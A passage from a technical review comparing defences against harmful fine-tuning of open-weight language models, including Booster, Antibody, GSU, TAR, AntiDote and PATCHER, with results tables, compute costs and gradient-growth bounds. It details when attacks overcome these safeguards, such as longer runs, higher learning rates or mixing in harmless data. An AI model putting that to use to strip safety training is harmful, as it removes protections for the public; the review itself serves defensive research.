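Nguyen and colleagues first analyse a fine-tuning step as if the harmful gradients were exactly zero. Only the harmless examples then change the weights, and they barely affect the answers to harmful prompts, because the two kinds of text depend on the weights in different ways. But the harmful gradients are small rather than zero, and if they point in a consistent direction, their effects add up over thousands of updates.

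In the clean-data tests on GSM8K with 20% harmful examples, Booster's harmful score rose as the harm accumulated, from 1.6% with 500 training examples to 9.1% with 1,000 and 44.5% with 2,500. The attack with 2,500 examples ran for about 3,100 steps.

Antibody therefore also intervenes while the customer's fine-tuning is running. For each example in a batch, it compares how likely the model finds the supplied answer with how likely it finds a stock refusal:

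r = log[π(answer | prompt)/π(refusal | prompt)],

where π is the model's probability. A softmax over the batch turns these scores into weights that sum to one. In a batch of two, a harmless example with r = 3 and a harmful one with r = −2 would get weights of 0.993 and 0.007. The scheme relies on the model still preferring to refuse, so it would fail if the harmful data wore that preference away. To guard against this, Antibody adds a third loss during the defender's training, which teaches the model to refuse even after a simulated harmful step.

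The ablation adds these parts one at a time. Each row gives the average of three runs in which Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned with LoRA for about 1,250 steps on GSM8K with 20% harmful data.

| Defence | Harmful answers (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.94 | 10.90 |
| With flattening | 13.02 | 16.00 |
| With flattening and weighted fine-tuning | 4.44 | 13.83 |
| With flattening, weighting and the refusal loss | 1.24 | 15.07 |

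Flattening removes a little under half of the harmful answers, and the rest of the defence removes most of those that remain. Because the rows are cumulative, they don't measure how well the weighting would work on an unflattened model. The refusal loss does little without the weighting. Added to Booster alone, it lowered the harmful score from 9.1% to 5.3% with 1,000 examples but raised it from 44.5% to 48.5% with 2,500.

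When Nguyen and colleagues extended the attack from 10 to 100 epochs, the full Antibody defence kept the harmful score below 10%, while Booster's score rose steeply. Antibody began to fail when the learning rate reached 10⁻⁴, ten times the default. It was also weaker on AlpacaEval, where 24.2% of its answers were harmful after roughly 4,400 steps, compared with 36.9% of Booster's. On Gemma-2-9B with SST2, 11.3% of Antibody's answers were harmful after 2,000 steps.

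Much of this strength may come from adding a second stage of any kind. Lisa, an older method, alternates between the customer's data and safe examples during fine-tuning and keeps the weights from drifting far in either phase. Huang and colleagues combined it with Booster on Llama-2-7B. After 4,000 LoRA steps on GSM8K with 10% harmful data, 38.5% of answers were harmful with Booster alone, 9.8% with Lisa alone and 2.0% with both. Accuracy on the customer's task fell from 21.3% with Booster alone to 16.1% with both.

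Nguyen and colleagues compared this combination with Antibody in their own tests with 20% harmful data. On Llama-2-7B, the average harmful scores over three tasks were 1.8% for the combination and 1.3% for Antibody. On Gemma-2-9B, the combination had the lower average, at 2.7% compared with 4.7% for Antibody.

An attacker with open weights would skip either second stage, so the ablation result for flattening alone is the relevant one in that case. But that result comes from a LoRA attack in which four out of five examples were harmless.

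### Adding a perturbation of the embeddings

A weight penalty and an embedding perturbation act on different parts of the computation, so a defender can use both. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combines them in a method called VaccineBooster. Each training step first computes Booster's difference between two harmful gradients. It then shifts the outputs of the attention layers in the direction that most increases the loss on safe answers, and computes the safety gradient under that shift. The update adds this safety gradient to Booster's difference. Each step takes about four gradient computations.

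They defended Llama-2-7B, then attacked it using LoRA, with one pass over 500 purely harmful examples. That is 125 steps if the attack used the defence's batch size of four. They scored the answers with OpenAI's moderation tool, where lower is safer, and counted explicit refusals. Combining the gradient difference with the embedding perturbation gave the safest answers, with a score of 0.315 and 20% refusals. The gradient difference alone scored 0.401 with 50% refusals, and the embedding perturbation alone scored 0.411 with 30%.

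Akram and colleagues suggest that the embedding perturbation makes the content safer while the gradient difference preserves refusals. The claim about content has some support, because raising the perturbation's strength from 0.5 to 4 lowered the moderation score from 0.340 to 0.221, though the score did not fall with every increase.

The claim about refusals is much weaker. The test used ten prompts, so the reported 50% and 20% are five refusals and two. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35). A second run of the combined defence with identical settings produced four refusals. The test also included no undefended model for comparison.

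A bigger problem with the experiment as a test of gradient penalties is that Akram and colleagues weighted the gradient difference by 0.001, where Booster uses 5. Both use a simulated step of 0.1, so the effective weight on the gradient norm is 5,000 times smaller than Booster's. They varied the weight between 0.0001 and 0.1 and found no steady effect on refusals, but even 0.1 is a fiftieth of Booster's default. In Booster's own tests, 25.6% of answers were still harmful at a weight of 0.1. Akram and colleagues' Booster-Only variant may therefore be close to ordinary safety training.

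Huang and colleagues had already run a larger test of the same pairing, combining Vaccine and Booster on Llama-2-7B with only 500 safe examples for the defence and 1,000 test prompts. After 1,000 LoRA steps on SST2 with 10% harmful data, adding Vaccine's embedding perturbation roughly halved Booster's harmful score, from 12.2% to 6.0%. After 5,000 steps, the score fell only from 71.8% to 68.7%.

### Closing the gates inside the network

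Booster and Antibody were built to preserve refusals, while Gradient-Sealed Unlearning (GSU) aims to stop a model from learning a forbidden subject after release. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present GSU in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. They consider a model with open weights and an attacker who updates all of them.

Their starting point is a bound on what one attack step can achieve. Let C(θ) be a smooth score for the forbidden capability, and let gₐ be the gradient of the attacker's training loss. Let P be the projection onto the weight directions that affect C. If C changes by at most L per unit of distance moved, then

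C(θ − ηgₐ) − C(θ) ≤ ηL‖Pgₐ‖ + O(η²).

To first order, the gain is −η∇C·gₐ. Since ∇C lies entirely in the directions that P keeps, only the part of gₐ in those directions contributes, and the dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. The bound resembles the earlier result that one step lowers the harmful loss by about η‖g‖², but it is linear in the gradient rather than quadratic because the capability score and the attacker's loss are different functions. The neglected term can be as large as a constant times η²‖gₐ‖², which depends on the whole gradient and not only the projected part, so a small projected gradient guarantees little when the step is large.

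A model with a low score at release can still have a large gradient. In an example from Li and colleagues, a network's output on a forbidden input is w·a, where a is the activation of a hidden unit and w is the weight applied to it. Setting w to zero makes the output zero whatever a is. If the attacker trains towards an output of 1 with a squared-error loss, the gradient on w has length a, and one step with learning rate η raises the output from zero to ηa². Networks with a = 1 and a = 0.1 therefore behave identically at release, but the second has a gradient a tenth as long, and the first step raises its output by a hundredth as much. After that step w is no longer zero, so the attacker's next step also raises a, and the protection starts to weaken.

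Li and colleagues then looked for the same gap in a real model. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, so a model can't know the answers unless someone trains it on them. They trained Qwen3.5-2B, which has two billion weights, on 180 of the authors and kept 20 back. They applied several unlearning methods to some of the facts about those 20, then fine-tuned on 160 other facts about them for 100 steps, updating all the model's weights.

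The tests measured extraction strength, the share of an answer, counted back from its end, that the model predicts without a mistake. After the attacker's training, it rose from 0.112 to 0.326 for a model treated with NPO, which lowers the probability of unwanted answers relative to a frozen copy of the model. It rose from 0.032 to 0.257 with RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representations of the unwanted text. Suppressing the outputs had not stopped the model from learning. Because the test facts were the same ones the attacker trained on, the scores measure how readily the model memorises new material, not whether it recovers information hidden in its weights.

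Next, they tested whether a defender could predict where in the network the learning would happen. They briefly fine-tuned a disposable copy on the defender's 80 facts and recorded how much the average activation of each channel, a hidden unit in the network's feed-forward layers, changed. Then they did the same for an attack on the 160 other facts. When the changes were ranked within each layer, the two sets had a correlation of 0.617, and the correlation was positive in all 24 layers. This is useful for a defender, but it may overstate how specific the channels are, because some may change a lot under any fine-tuning. A comparison with unrelated training data would show how many do.

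To test whether these channels matter, Li and colleagues blocked updates to the top 10% in each layer during a 100-step attack, rescaling the remaining updates to keep the overall step the same length. The gain in extraction strength fell by 24.35%, more than when they blocked the same number of random channels. The chosen channels therefore contribute to the learning, but about three quarters of it still occurred when they were blocked.

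A defender can't freeze channels in somebody else's training run, so GSU is designed to get a similar effect from the released weights by using the shape of the activation function. In the Llama and Qwen models, each channel has a gate that applies the function SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) to its input x. By the chain rule, the gradient for the gate's weights has the slope of SiLU at x as a factor. That slope is 0.5 at x = 0, about −0.05 at x = −4 and about −0.001 at x = −9. If forbidden text drives a gate's input far enough below zero, the gate's weights receive almost no gradient from that text.

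The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a disposable copy on forbidden data for 100 updates and find the gates whose inputs rise most.
2. Discard the copy and return to the original weights.
3. Train those weights with a penalty on the squared amount by which the selected gate inputs exceed a negative threshold, alongside losses that suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ability.

Li and colleagues justify this design by saying that penalising the gradient norm directly requires second-order differentiation, which takes a lot of computation. But the work they cite for this, by Zhao and colleagues, avoids second-order differentiation by using a finite difference, so the design saves only about one gradient evaluation per training step. In exchange, the defender controls just one factor of the gradient, in about 5% of the channels in two to four layers, rather than the whole gradient.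 The experiments don't include Booster or any other explicit penalty on the harmful gradient norm, so they can't show whether this trade is worthwhile.

Measurements suggest that GSU only partly seals the gates. On the attacker's data, it lowered the average size of the slope in the selected gates of Qwen3.5-2B from 0.400 to 0.308. Only 3.3% of the gate inputs fell below the threshold of −4. Ten epochs of attack (130 full-parameter updates) raised the average to 0.374, undoing about 70% of the reduction.

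### Sealed gates and flat forgetting

The closest competitor in these tests, NPO+SAM, applies sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to the unlearning method NPO. NPO's loss is low when the unwanted answers are unlikely, so SAM's uphill step makes them more likely, which is what the attacker wants. NPO+SAM therefore amounts to a one-step look-ahead that also rewards a high loss on harmful data.

It differs from Booster's penalty in that, for a single answer, the gradient of the NPO loss is the harmful gradient multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes less likely. When this factor is small, the NPO loss can look flat even though the gradient the attacker will use is still large.

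Li and colleagues compared the two methods on six models by fine-tuning all the weights on 200 TOFU facts. The table gives extraction strength in percent after five epochs, or 65 updates. The defender had different facts about the same authors in one setting and exactly the attacker's facts in the other.

| Model | Undefended | GSU, different facts | NPO+SAM, different facts | GSU, same facts | NPO+SAM, same facts |
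|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 12.4 | 13.7 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4 | 19.9 | 21.4 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 21.3 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.7 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 9.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 45.1 | 48.1 |

GSU beat NPO+SAM on all six models when the defender's facts differed from the attacker's, though often narrowly, and lost on four of the six when the facts were the same. The choice of method mattered much less than which facts the defender had. When the defender had the attacker's own facts, both methods halved the undefended score or nearly did. A real defender would have, at best, different facts about the same people, and in that case neither method protected the largest model at all.

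The Qwen3.5-2B results raise doubts about the proposed mechanism, in which a smaller gradient should slow learning. Over ten epochs, extraction strength rose from 3.4% to 5.4% with GSU, from 4.7% to 5.5% with NPO+SAM and from 6.0% to 6.9% with no defence. The GSU model ended lowest because it started lowest, and it gained more than the others. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not establish slower learning. The learning rate in this test was also so low that even the undefended model learned very little.

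Removing the seal from GSU raised the average extraction strength over the first five epochs from 4.2% to 5.0%, so the seal contributes something. Choosing the gates at random gave 5.2%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

GSU's results on hazardous knowledge look stronger, although another defence came within one percentage point of GSU in each test. Li and colleagues defended Zephyr-7B with half of a collection of biology documents and attacked it with the other half, in 150 full-parameter updates at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶. After 125 updates, accuracy on the biology part of WMDP was 65.4% for the original model, 38.5% with NPO+SAM, 34.8% with RMU and 34.1% with GSU. On the cyber part, accuracy was 43.8% for the original model, 31.1% with plain NPO and 30.2% with GSU.

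The gap between GSU and RMU on biology is well within the sampling error of a test with 1,273 questions, even though RMU does not control gradients. Ordinary suppression therefore seems to do nearly as well as sealing against an attack of 150 updates, which is far shorter than the 1,000 to 5,000 that Tamirisa and colleagues consider reasonable.

GSU had little effect on harmless fine-tuning. After two epochs of training on economics text, each of three GSU-sealed models, with one to three billion parameters, had a loss within 0.005 of its undefended counterpart's.

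### Turning the harmful gradient instead of shrinking it

SEAM leaves the attacker a gradient to follow but changes where it leads. It trains the model so that the gradient on harmful data points against the gradient on ordinary data. If b is the loss on ordinary tasks and φ is the angle between its gradient and g, one step of harmful fine-tuning changes b by about

−η‖∇b‖‖g‖cos φ.

When the two gradients point in opposite directions, cos φ is −1, and any step that improves the model's harmful answers makes it worse at everything else. Nguyen and colleagues describe SEAM as an optimisation trap and group it with a similar defence, CTRAP. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model so that, at the shifted weights, it answers ordinary prompts with a fixed string such as "error error". An attacker who then fine-tunes on harmful data should end up with a useless model.

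The cosine depends on g, so training it also involves products with the Hessian, which a defender can estimate from differences between gradients, as Booster does. But the two ideas conflict. In the formula, the damage to b is proportional to ‖g‖, so a trap needs a large harmful gradient, which a norm penalty is meant to shrink. A trap also depends on the attacker training only on harmful data. An attacker who mixes in ordinary examples lowers b at the same time, which could repair the damage as it occurs.

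## How is a longer attack simulated, and how much more does it cost?

Booster simulates one attack step before each of its updates. Bi-level training simulates K steps, and each round has four parts:

1. Copy the current weights, so that θ₀ = θ.
2. Fine-tune the copy on harmful data for K steps, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇h(θₜ).
3. Evaluate a loss D at the attacked weights θ_K. The defender chooses D, which could be the alignment loss f or the negative of the harmful loss h.
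4. Work out how D(θ_K) would change if the starting weights changed, update θ accordingly and discard the copy.

The fourth part is the hard one, because D depends on where the attack ends and the defender can move only where it starts.

### Going back through the attack

As with the ideal objective, every attack step adds one factor of (I − ηH) to the chain rule, so the exact gradient with respect to the starting weights is

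∇[D(θ_K)] = (I − ηH(θ₀))(I − ηH(θ₁)) ··· (I − ηH(θ_K₋₁)) ∇D(θ_K).

This expression is the unrolled meta-gradient, which software evaluates from right to left. It starts with v = ∇D(θ_K) and replaces v with v − ηH(θₜ)v for each step from t = K − 1 down to t = 0. Each replacement requires a Hessian-vector product, which takes about as much compute as two gradients. A single defence step requires K attack gradients, K of these products, one gradient of D and one gradient on ordinary safe answers. The total is equivalent to roughly 3K + 2 gradients, or 194 for K = 64.

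Memory is usually the tighter limit. For a model with eight billion weights, the 64 snapshots of the weights that this calculation needs take up about a terabyte. Keeping every eighth snapshot and recomputing the ones in between reduces this to about 240 GB, but requires running most of the attack twice. If the simulated attacker uses AdamW, each snapshot is about three times as large because it must also include the two running averages that AdamW keeps for each weight.

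### Treating the attack as a fixed shift

The first-order meta-gradient replaces every factor (I − ηH) with the identity matrix I. This leaves ∇D(θ_K), the gradient at the attacked weights, which the defender applies directly to the starting weights.

The attack displacement is δ = θ_K − θ, so D(θ_K) = D(θ + δ). If δ were constant, the gradient with respect to θ would be exactly ∇D(θ + δ). The first-order method uses this gradient, so it treats the attack as a fixed shift that doesn't depend on where the attacker starts. It requires no snapshots or Hessian-vector products, and a defence step takes K + 2 gradients. Booster is the case K = 1, with a normalised step and the drop in harmful loss as the defender's loss, so it takes three gradients per step.

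The earlier quadratic, h = ½x² + 2y², illustrates the error. If the attacker starts at (3, 1) and takes five steps with η = 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.6, so the attack ends at about (1.77, 0.08). The defender wants to move the starting point so that h is higher where the attack ends. The first-order method estimates the gradient for this as (1.77, 0.31), but the exact gradient is (1.05, 0.02). The estimate is too large by a factor of 1.7 in the x component and 13 in the y component.

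The attack descends so quickly in the steep y direction that it removes almost any advantage the defender creates there. The first-order gradient doesn't account for this, so the defender puts effort into changes that the attacker undoes in a few steps. Where the curvature is negative, the factor is larger than one, so the attack magnifies small differences in the starting point and the first-order method understates how much the defender could achieve. Both errors grow with the learning rate, the curvature and the number of steps. The approximation is therefore least reliable for long attacks, for which the exact gradient also takes the most computation.

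### From self-destructing models to TAR

In 2022, Henderson and colleagues applied this kind of simulation to harmful fine-tuning and described the resulting models as self-destructing. They called the problem task blocking and their algorithm Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring (MLAC). Meta-learning normally uses an inner and an outer loop to find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. MLAC uses the same loops to find weights from which a model learns the harmful task poorly, by rewarding high attacker loss during the simulated fine-tuning. They tested it by trying to stop a BERT-style language model, small by current standards, from learning to extract demographic information.

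Tamirisa and colleagues applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion weights. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. They use Random Mapping as the safeguard for hazardous knowledge. It assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model to align its internal representations of hazardous text with those vectors. They rely on the chat model's existing training for refusals.

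TAR then repeats the following outer step, 750 times for hazardous knowledge and 100 times for refusals:

1. Sample an attack from a prepared set and run it for 64 steps from the current weights.
2. At every fourth attack step, compute the gradient of a tamper-resistance loss on one held-out batch and add it to a running total.
3. At the unattacked weights, compute the gradient of a retain loss that preserves ordinary ability.
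4. Update the weights with a weighted sum of the two gradients.

Evaluating the loss along the path saves a lot of computation, because a single run of 64 steps provides sixteen attacks of different lengths that would otherwise need sixteen separate runs. The sixteen are closely related, so they give the defender less variety than independent attacks would. The attacks in the prepared set add some variety because they use different data. One fine-tunes on harmless text before hazardous text, and Tamirisa and colleagues added it after attacks of that type had broken an earlier version of the defense.

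The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a great deal. MLAC's loss, the negative of the attacker's own, did poorly here. The model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, while the loss at later steps stayed low. Any defence that simulates only one step risks the same failure, because a defender who checked only that step would have counted the model as a success.

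For hazardous knowledge, TAR instead maximises the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all tokens. Entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so the defender gains nothing by pushing a few early steps to extremes. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step. Tamirisa and colleagues say they aim to flatten the attacker's loss at a high value instead of just raising its starting point. A gradient penalty serves the same purpose.

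For refusals, the tamper-resistance loss is the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss, which is low when the model favours a refusal over the harmful answer that the simulated attacker trains on.

The retain loss combines the usual cross-entropy on ordinary text with the squared distance between the model's internal representations of that text and those of the model before tamper-resistance training. The tamper-resistance gradient gets four times the weight of the retain gradient for biology and cybersecurity, three times the weight for chemistry, and one-tenth the weight for refusals.

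Each outer step takes 64 attack gradients, 16 tamper-resistance gradients and one retain gradient, which makes 81 per step and about 61,000 over 750 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues split the weights, gradients and optimiser state across eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, but still had to move the defender's optimiser to the CPU while a simulated attack was running. They also had to compute the 16 tamper-resistance gradients one after another because they could not hold 16 computations in memory at once. They needed these measures even with the first-order method. The snapshots for an exact gradient would take up more than the GPUs' combined 640 GB.

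In tests with 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, longer simulations protected the model for longer, but the compute needed for each update grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. The researchers chose 64 steps as a compromise.

### A network in place of the attacker

One way to avoid that growth is to stop running the attack. *AntiDote*, by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, instead trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the attacker's weight changes directly. The hypernetwork takes the activations in one layer of the defended model as that model processes a harmful prompt, and outputs a pair of LoRA matrices for the same layer, which temporarily compromise the model.

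Training alternates between two phases of equal length. In the first, the defender's weights stay fixed while the hypernetwork learns to produce matrices that make the model prefer harmful answers. In the second, the hypernetwork stays fixed while the defender trains a rank-16 LoRA adapter to make the model prefer safe answers even with those matrices in place. The defender also trains the adapter on general tasks with the matrices removed. For these tasks, the loss combines cross-entropy with a penalty for drifting from the base model's predictions.

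Sanyal and colleagues give two arguments for the substitution. First, generating the matrices is far faster than even one step of fine-tuning, whatever the size of the model. Second, because a network generates them, the whole computation is differentiable, so the defender's gradient can include how the attack changes with the defence, which the first-order method leaves out.

But the gradient is exact only for the attack the hypernetwork produces. A real attacker trains the weights by gradient descent on a dataset, and nothing in this training makes the generated matrices resemble the result. The matrices also change from prompt to prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model uses the same weights for all prompts. The simulated attacks could therefore be stronger than real ones in some respects and fail to cover them in others.

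The saving is also smaller than the first argument suggests, because training the hypernetwork requires sending gradients through the language model. If the phases are equally long, each defence step comes with one hypernetwork step, so the total is about three gradient computations: one for the hypernetwork, one on the compromised model and one on the clean model. Collecting the activations also takes extra forward passes. The gradient count is close to Booster's, and Sanyal and colleagues did find AntiDote nearly as fast as Booster on a model with 12 billion weights. AntiDote used 73.6 GB of memory, compared with Booster's 82.5 GB. They ran all their experiments on three A6000 GPUs.

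### One attack for many defence steps

The first-order method treats the displacement δ as a constant within each update. *PATCHER*, the algorithm in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, keeps the same δ for 1,000 updates.

PATCHER alternates between an attack stage and a defence stage, fifteen times in all. In the attack stage, it copies the model and fine-tunes all the copy's weights on harmful data for 300 steps. The difference between the new weights and the old ones is δ. In the defence stage, it holds δ fixed and makes 1,000 updates on safe answers, minimising

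½f(θ + δ) + ½f(θ).

The first term trains the model to answer safely after the attack, and the second trains it to answer safely as released. The harmful loss h appears only in the attack stage. The defender lowers a loss that cannot go below zero, which avoids the explosions seen in defences that reward a high h.

Without the second term, the defender could tune θ so that the model works properly only after the fixed δ is added, and the public would download a broken model. Tests with other weightings showed signs of this problem. Putting more than half of the weight on the first term drove the safe-answer loss at θ + δ well below the loss at θ. With all the weight on the first term, the trained model sometimes wrote incoherent answers.

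A reused displacement also goes out of date, because θ moves over several hundred updates and a new attack from there would not end at θ + δ. The paper's error bound suggests the effect is modest, since reuse adds only a term in the square of the learning rate. The paper compares three lengths of reuse on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion weights. The attack ran for 2,000 full-parameter steps on data that was 20% harmful. The last three columns give the attack success rate in percent on three sets of harmful prompts.

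| Defence steps per attack | Gradients per defence step | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 | 8.8 | 13.9 | 16.6 |
| 500 | 2.6 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |

In the algorithm, each defence step requires one gradient for each of its two losses, plus 300 divided by the number of defence steps that share the 300 attack steps. PATCHER's default is to share them across 1,000 defence steps, which requires the fewest gradients of the three settings but is the least robust. Sharing them across 500 instead adds 13% to the gradient count and recovers most of the lost robustness, which seems worthwhile. Sharing them across only 200 requires more gradients than Booster and adds little further benefit.

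Reuse works because a defence against one displacement also helps against others. Every attack stage drew new random samples of harmful data, yet the safe-answer loss rose more slowly in each successive attack. If the attacks had moved the model in unrelated directions, training against one would not have helped against the next.

A parallel version of PATCHER runs the two stages at the same time on separate GPUs, so the defender never waits for an attack to finish. However, the defender then trains against attacks that started from older weights, which made the defence somewhat weaker on most tests. For example, with BeaverTails as both the attacker's data and the test prompts, the attack success rate was 26.1%, compared with 18.1% for the sequential version.

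*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026) combines a reused displacement with a short new attack. The paper is about protecting images. Artists can add a nearly invisible pattern to a picture before publishing it, and a provider can train an image model to produce a designated high-contrast pattern when somebody tries to edit such a picture. If the weights are open, an attacker can fine-tune the model until it handles protected pictures normally again. The defender has to keep fine-tuning from removing the trained behaviour, as with a model trained to refuse harmful requests.

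At the start of each training epoch, their method copies the model, runs the attack over the whole training set and records the displacement Δ. For every training example in that epoch, it then starts from θ + Δ, takes three or five more attack steps and applies a first-order gradient from the point it reaches. The long attack moves the simulation far from the starting weights, and the short one adjusts for changes the defender has made since the epoch began. Kang and colleagues found that three to five steps alone covered only 2% to 4% of the distance a real attack travelled in ten epochs, compared with 59% with the epoch-long attack.

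The epoch-long attacks took 6.5 of the 36 hours of training on a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Most of the remaining time went to the main loop, where every example needs its own short attack. Epochs with five steps took about a third longer than epochs with three. Leaving out the epoch-long attacks would have cut training time by 18%, but a version trained without them lost its protection within one epoch of a real attack.

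Training in those 36 hours also covered a narrower range of attacks than planned. Kang and colleagues prepared 36 attack configurations, which differ in optimiser, learning rate, number of steps and the part of the model under attack. They used one per epoch in a fixed order but trained for only 20 epochs, so the last 16 never ran, including all 12 that attack the encoder and decoder together.

### Gradients, hours and gigabytes

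*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* gives the most direct comparison of running time and memory use, testing four of these methods on the same 1.5-billion-weight model. The hours and memory in the table are measurements. The gradient counts come from the algorithms, and the seconds per defence step come from dividing the hours by the number of steps.

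| Method | Defence steps | Gradients per defence step | Total gradients | Hours | Seconds per defence step | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 15,000 | 1 | 15,000 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 35.0 |
| PATCHER | 15,000 | 2.3 | 34,500 | 2.25 | 0.54 | 44.1 |
| TAR | 250 | 81 | 20,250 | 2.50 | 36 | 70.6 |
| Booster | 15,000 | 3 | 45,000 | 3.32 | 0.80 | 54.3 |

Counting gradients predicts training time well for PATCHER and Booster. By that count, PATCHER should take 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, and it took 2.25 times as long. Booster should take 3 times as long, and it took 3.32 times as long.

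TAR took fewer hours than Booster only because it made 250 updates, while the other methods made 15,000. The experimenters cut the number to keep TAR's training budget in line with the rest. Each TAR update took 36 seconds, 45 times as long as Booster's and 67 times as long as PATCHER's, so 15,000 of them would have taken 150 hours. The short run may also have put TAR at a disadvantage in the robustness tests, although Tamirisa and colleagues used only 100 updates for their own refusal experiments.

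TAR also took 2.50 hours, well above the 1.35 expected from its gradient count. Part of the gap is due to the DPO loss, which processes two answers for every prompt. Another part may come from setting up a new optimiser for every attack and moving the defender's optimiser aside. The count is also based on one simulated attack per update. The experiment used three attackers with different learning rates, and running all three for each update would take 241 gradients instead of 81.

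The reused attack also needed less memory than the gradient penalty. PATCHER needed about 9 GB more than ordinary training, mainly to store δ, and Booster needed about 19 GB more. The parallel version of PATCHER finished in 1.55 hours but used 91 GB across its GPUs. If each stage had one GPU, it used 3.1 GPU-hours, more than the sequential version, so it suits developers with little time and spare hardware. TAR needed the most memory of the sequential methods. The experimenters repeatedly ran out of memory when they tried to train it on Llama-3-8B, so they had to test the published model instead.

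These figures exclude tuning, which can easily take longer than the final run. The experimenters chose Booster's step length and penalty weight from a grid of sixteen combinations. If every combination had a full training run, the search would have taken about 53 hours. PATCHER has its own settings, including the attack length, the reuse length and the balance between its two loss terms, and the experimenters compared values for each of these too.

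If a defence simulates a new first-order attack of K steps at every update, each defence step takes K + 2 gradients. Booster takes three, which is fewer than any simulation longer than one step. When k defence steps share one attack, the average falls to 2 + K/k gradients per defence step, which is below three whenever K is smaller than k. A defender who refreshes the attack every 1,000 updates can therefore simulate up to 1,000 attack steps without using more gradients than Booster.

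Computing the gradient penalty less often would also reduce computation. If Booster's two harmful gradients were computed only at every fourth update, for example, the average would fall to 1.5 gradients per update, although the penalty might then have less effect. In their standard forms, however, the reused simulation requires less computation than the penalty. For 1,000 updates against a 1,000-step attack, sharing one simulation across the updates cuts the total from about a million gradients to 3,000.

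## For how many attack steps does the starting gradient stay informative?

A small gradient at the released weights limits an attack for roughly 1/(ηL) steps, where η is the attacker's learning rate and L is the largest curvature along the attack's path. After that, the attacker's progress depends on how the harmful loss curves farther from those weights, which a penalty at the starting point does not control.

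### How fast a small gradient can grow

The harmful loss h is L-smooth if moving the weights by a distance d never changes its gradient by more than L·d. Under plain gradient descent, step t moves the weights by η‖gₜ‖, where gₜ is the harmful gradient at that step. The gradient can therefore lengthen by at most ηL‖gₜ‖ per step, and after t steps

‖gₜ‖ ≤ (1 + ηL)ᵗ‖g₀‖.

Adding up the lengths of T such steps gives a limit on the attack displacement:

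‖θ_T − θ₀‖ ≤ ‖g₀‖·((1 + ηL)ᵀ − 1)/L.

Both limits are proportional to ‖g₀‖, which is the reason to penalise it, but they also contain a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The table shows this factor for ηL = 0.01. The last column compares the largest possible displacement with that of an attack whose gradient norm stays at ‖g₀‖.

| Attack steps T | ηLT | Growth factor (1 + ηL)ᵀ | Largest displacement, relative to a constant gradient |
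|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 64 | 0.64 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 3 | 20 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 21,000 | 2,100 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 4 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁷ |

The growth factor is close to e^(ηLT), so the guarantee is useful only while ηLT is small. At 64 steps, the length of TAR's simulated attack, the starting gradient is still quite informative about how far the attacker can get. At 2,000 steps, the length of Booster's default test attack, the guarantee is so loose that a defender would need to shrink the gradient by a factor of several hundred million to compensate.

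The limit on the loss is looser still. Over T steps, h can fall by at most

‖g₀‖²·((1 + ηL)²ᵀ − 1)/(2L),

so the growth factor enters squared, and after 300 steps it contributes a factor of about 390. Smoothness alone can't give anything tighter, because a hilltop that curves downwards at the rate L in every direction reaches all three limits exactly.

The value 0.01 is only an illustration and corresponds to L = 1,000 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. A defender can estimate the largest curvature at a single point from repeated Hessian-vector products, but the argument depends on a value of L that holds at every point the attack reaches, and nobody knows that value in advance.

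Real fine-tuning also doesn't follow the average harmful gradient exactly. Small batches add noise, and in a hosted service the harmless examples push the weights too. If each step includes an extra push of length up to ην, the same derivation holds with ‖g₀‖ + ν in place of ‖g₀‖. Suppose ν is 1 and the penalty shortens the harmful gradient from 0.1 to 0.01. The limit on the displacement then falls by only 8%, because the extra push moves the model off the flat spot regardless of the initial harmful gradient. This is a worst case, since harmless examples may push in directions that hardly affect the harmful loss.

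### Three landscapes with the same starting gradient

The smoothness bound describes the worst case. In practice, the effect of a small gradient depends on the shape of the loss, and it is very different for each of three one-dimensional shapes.

If the harmful loss were a straight slope, its gradient would never change. An attacker who started with a gradient a tenth as long would need ten times as many steps to cover the same distance, and a hundred times as many to lower the loss by the same amount, because each step lowers the loss by the learning rate η times the squared gradient norm. A gradient penalty would then be an excellent defence, and a defender could work out how many steps an attack would need from a single measurement of the gradient.

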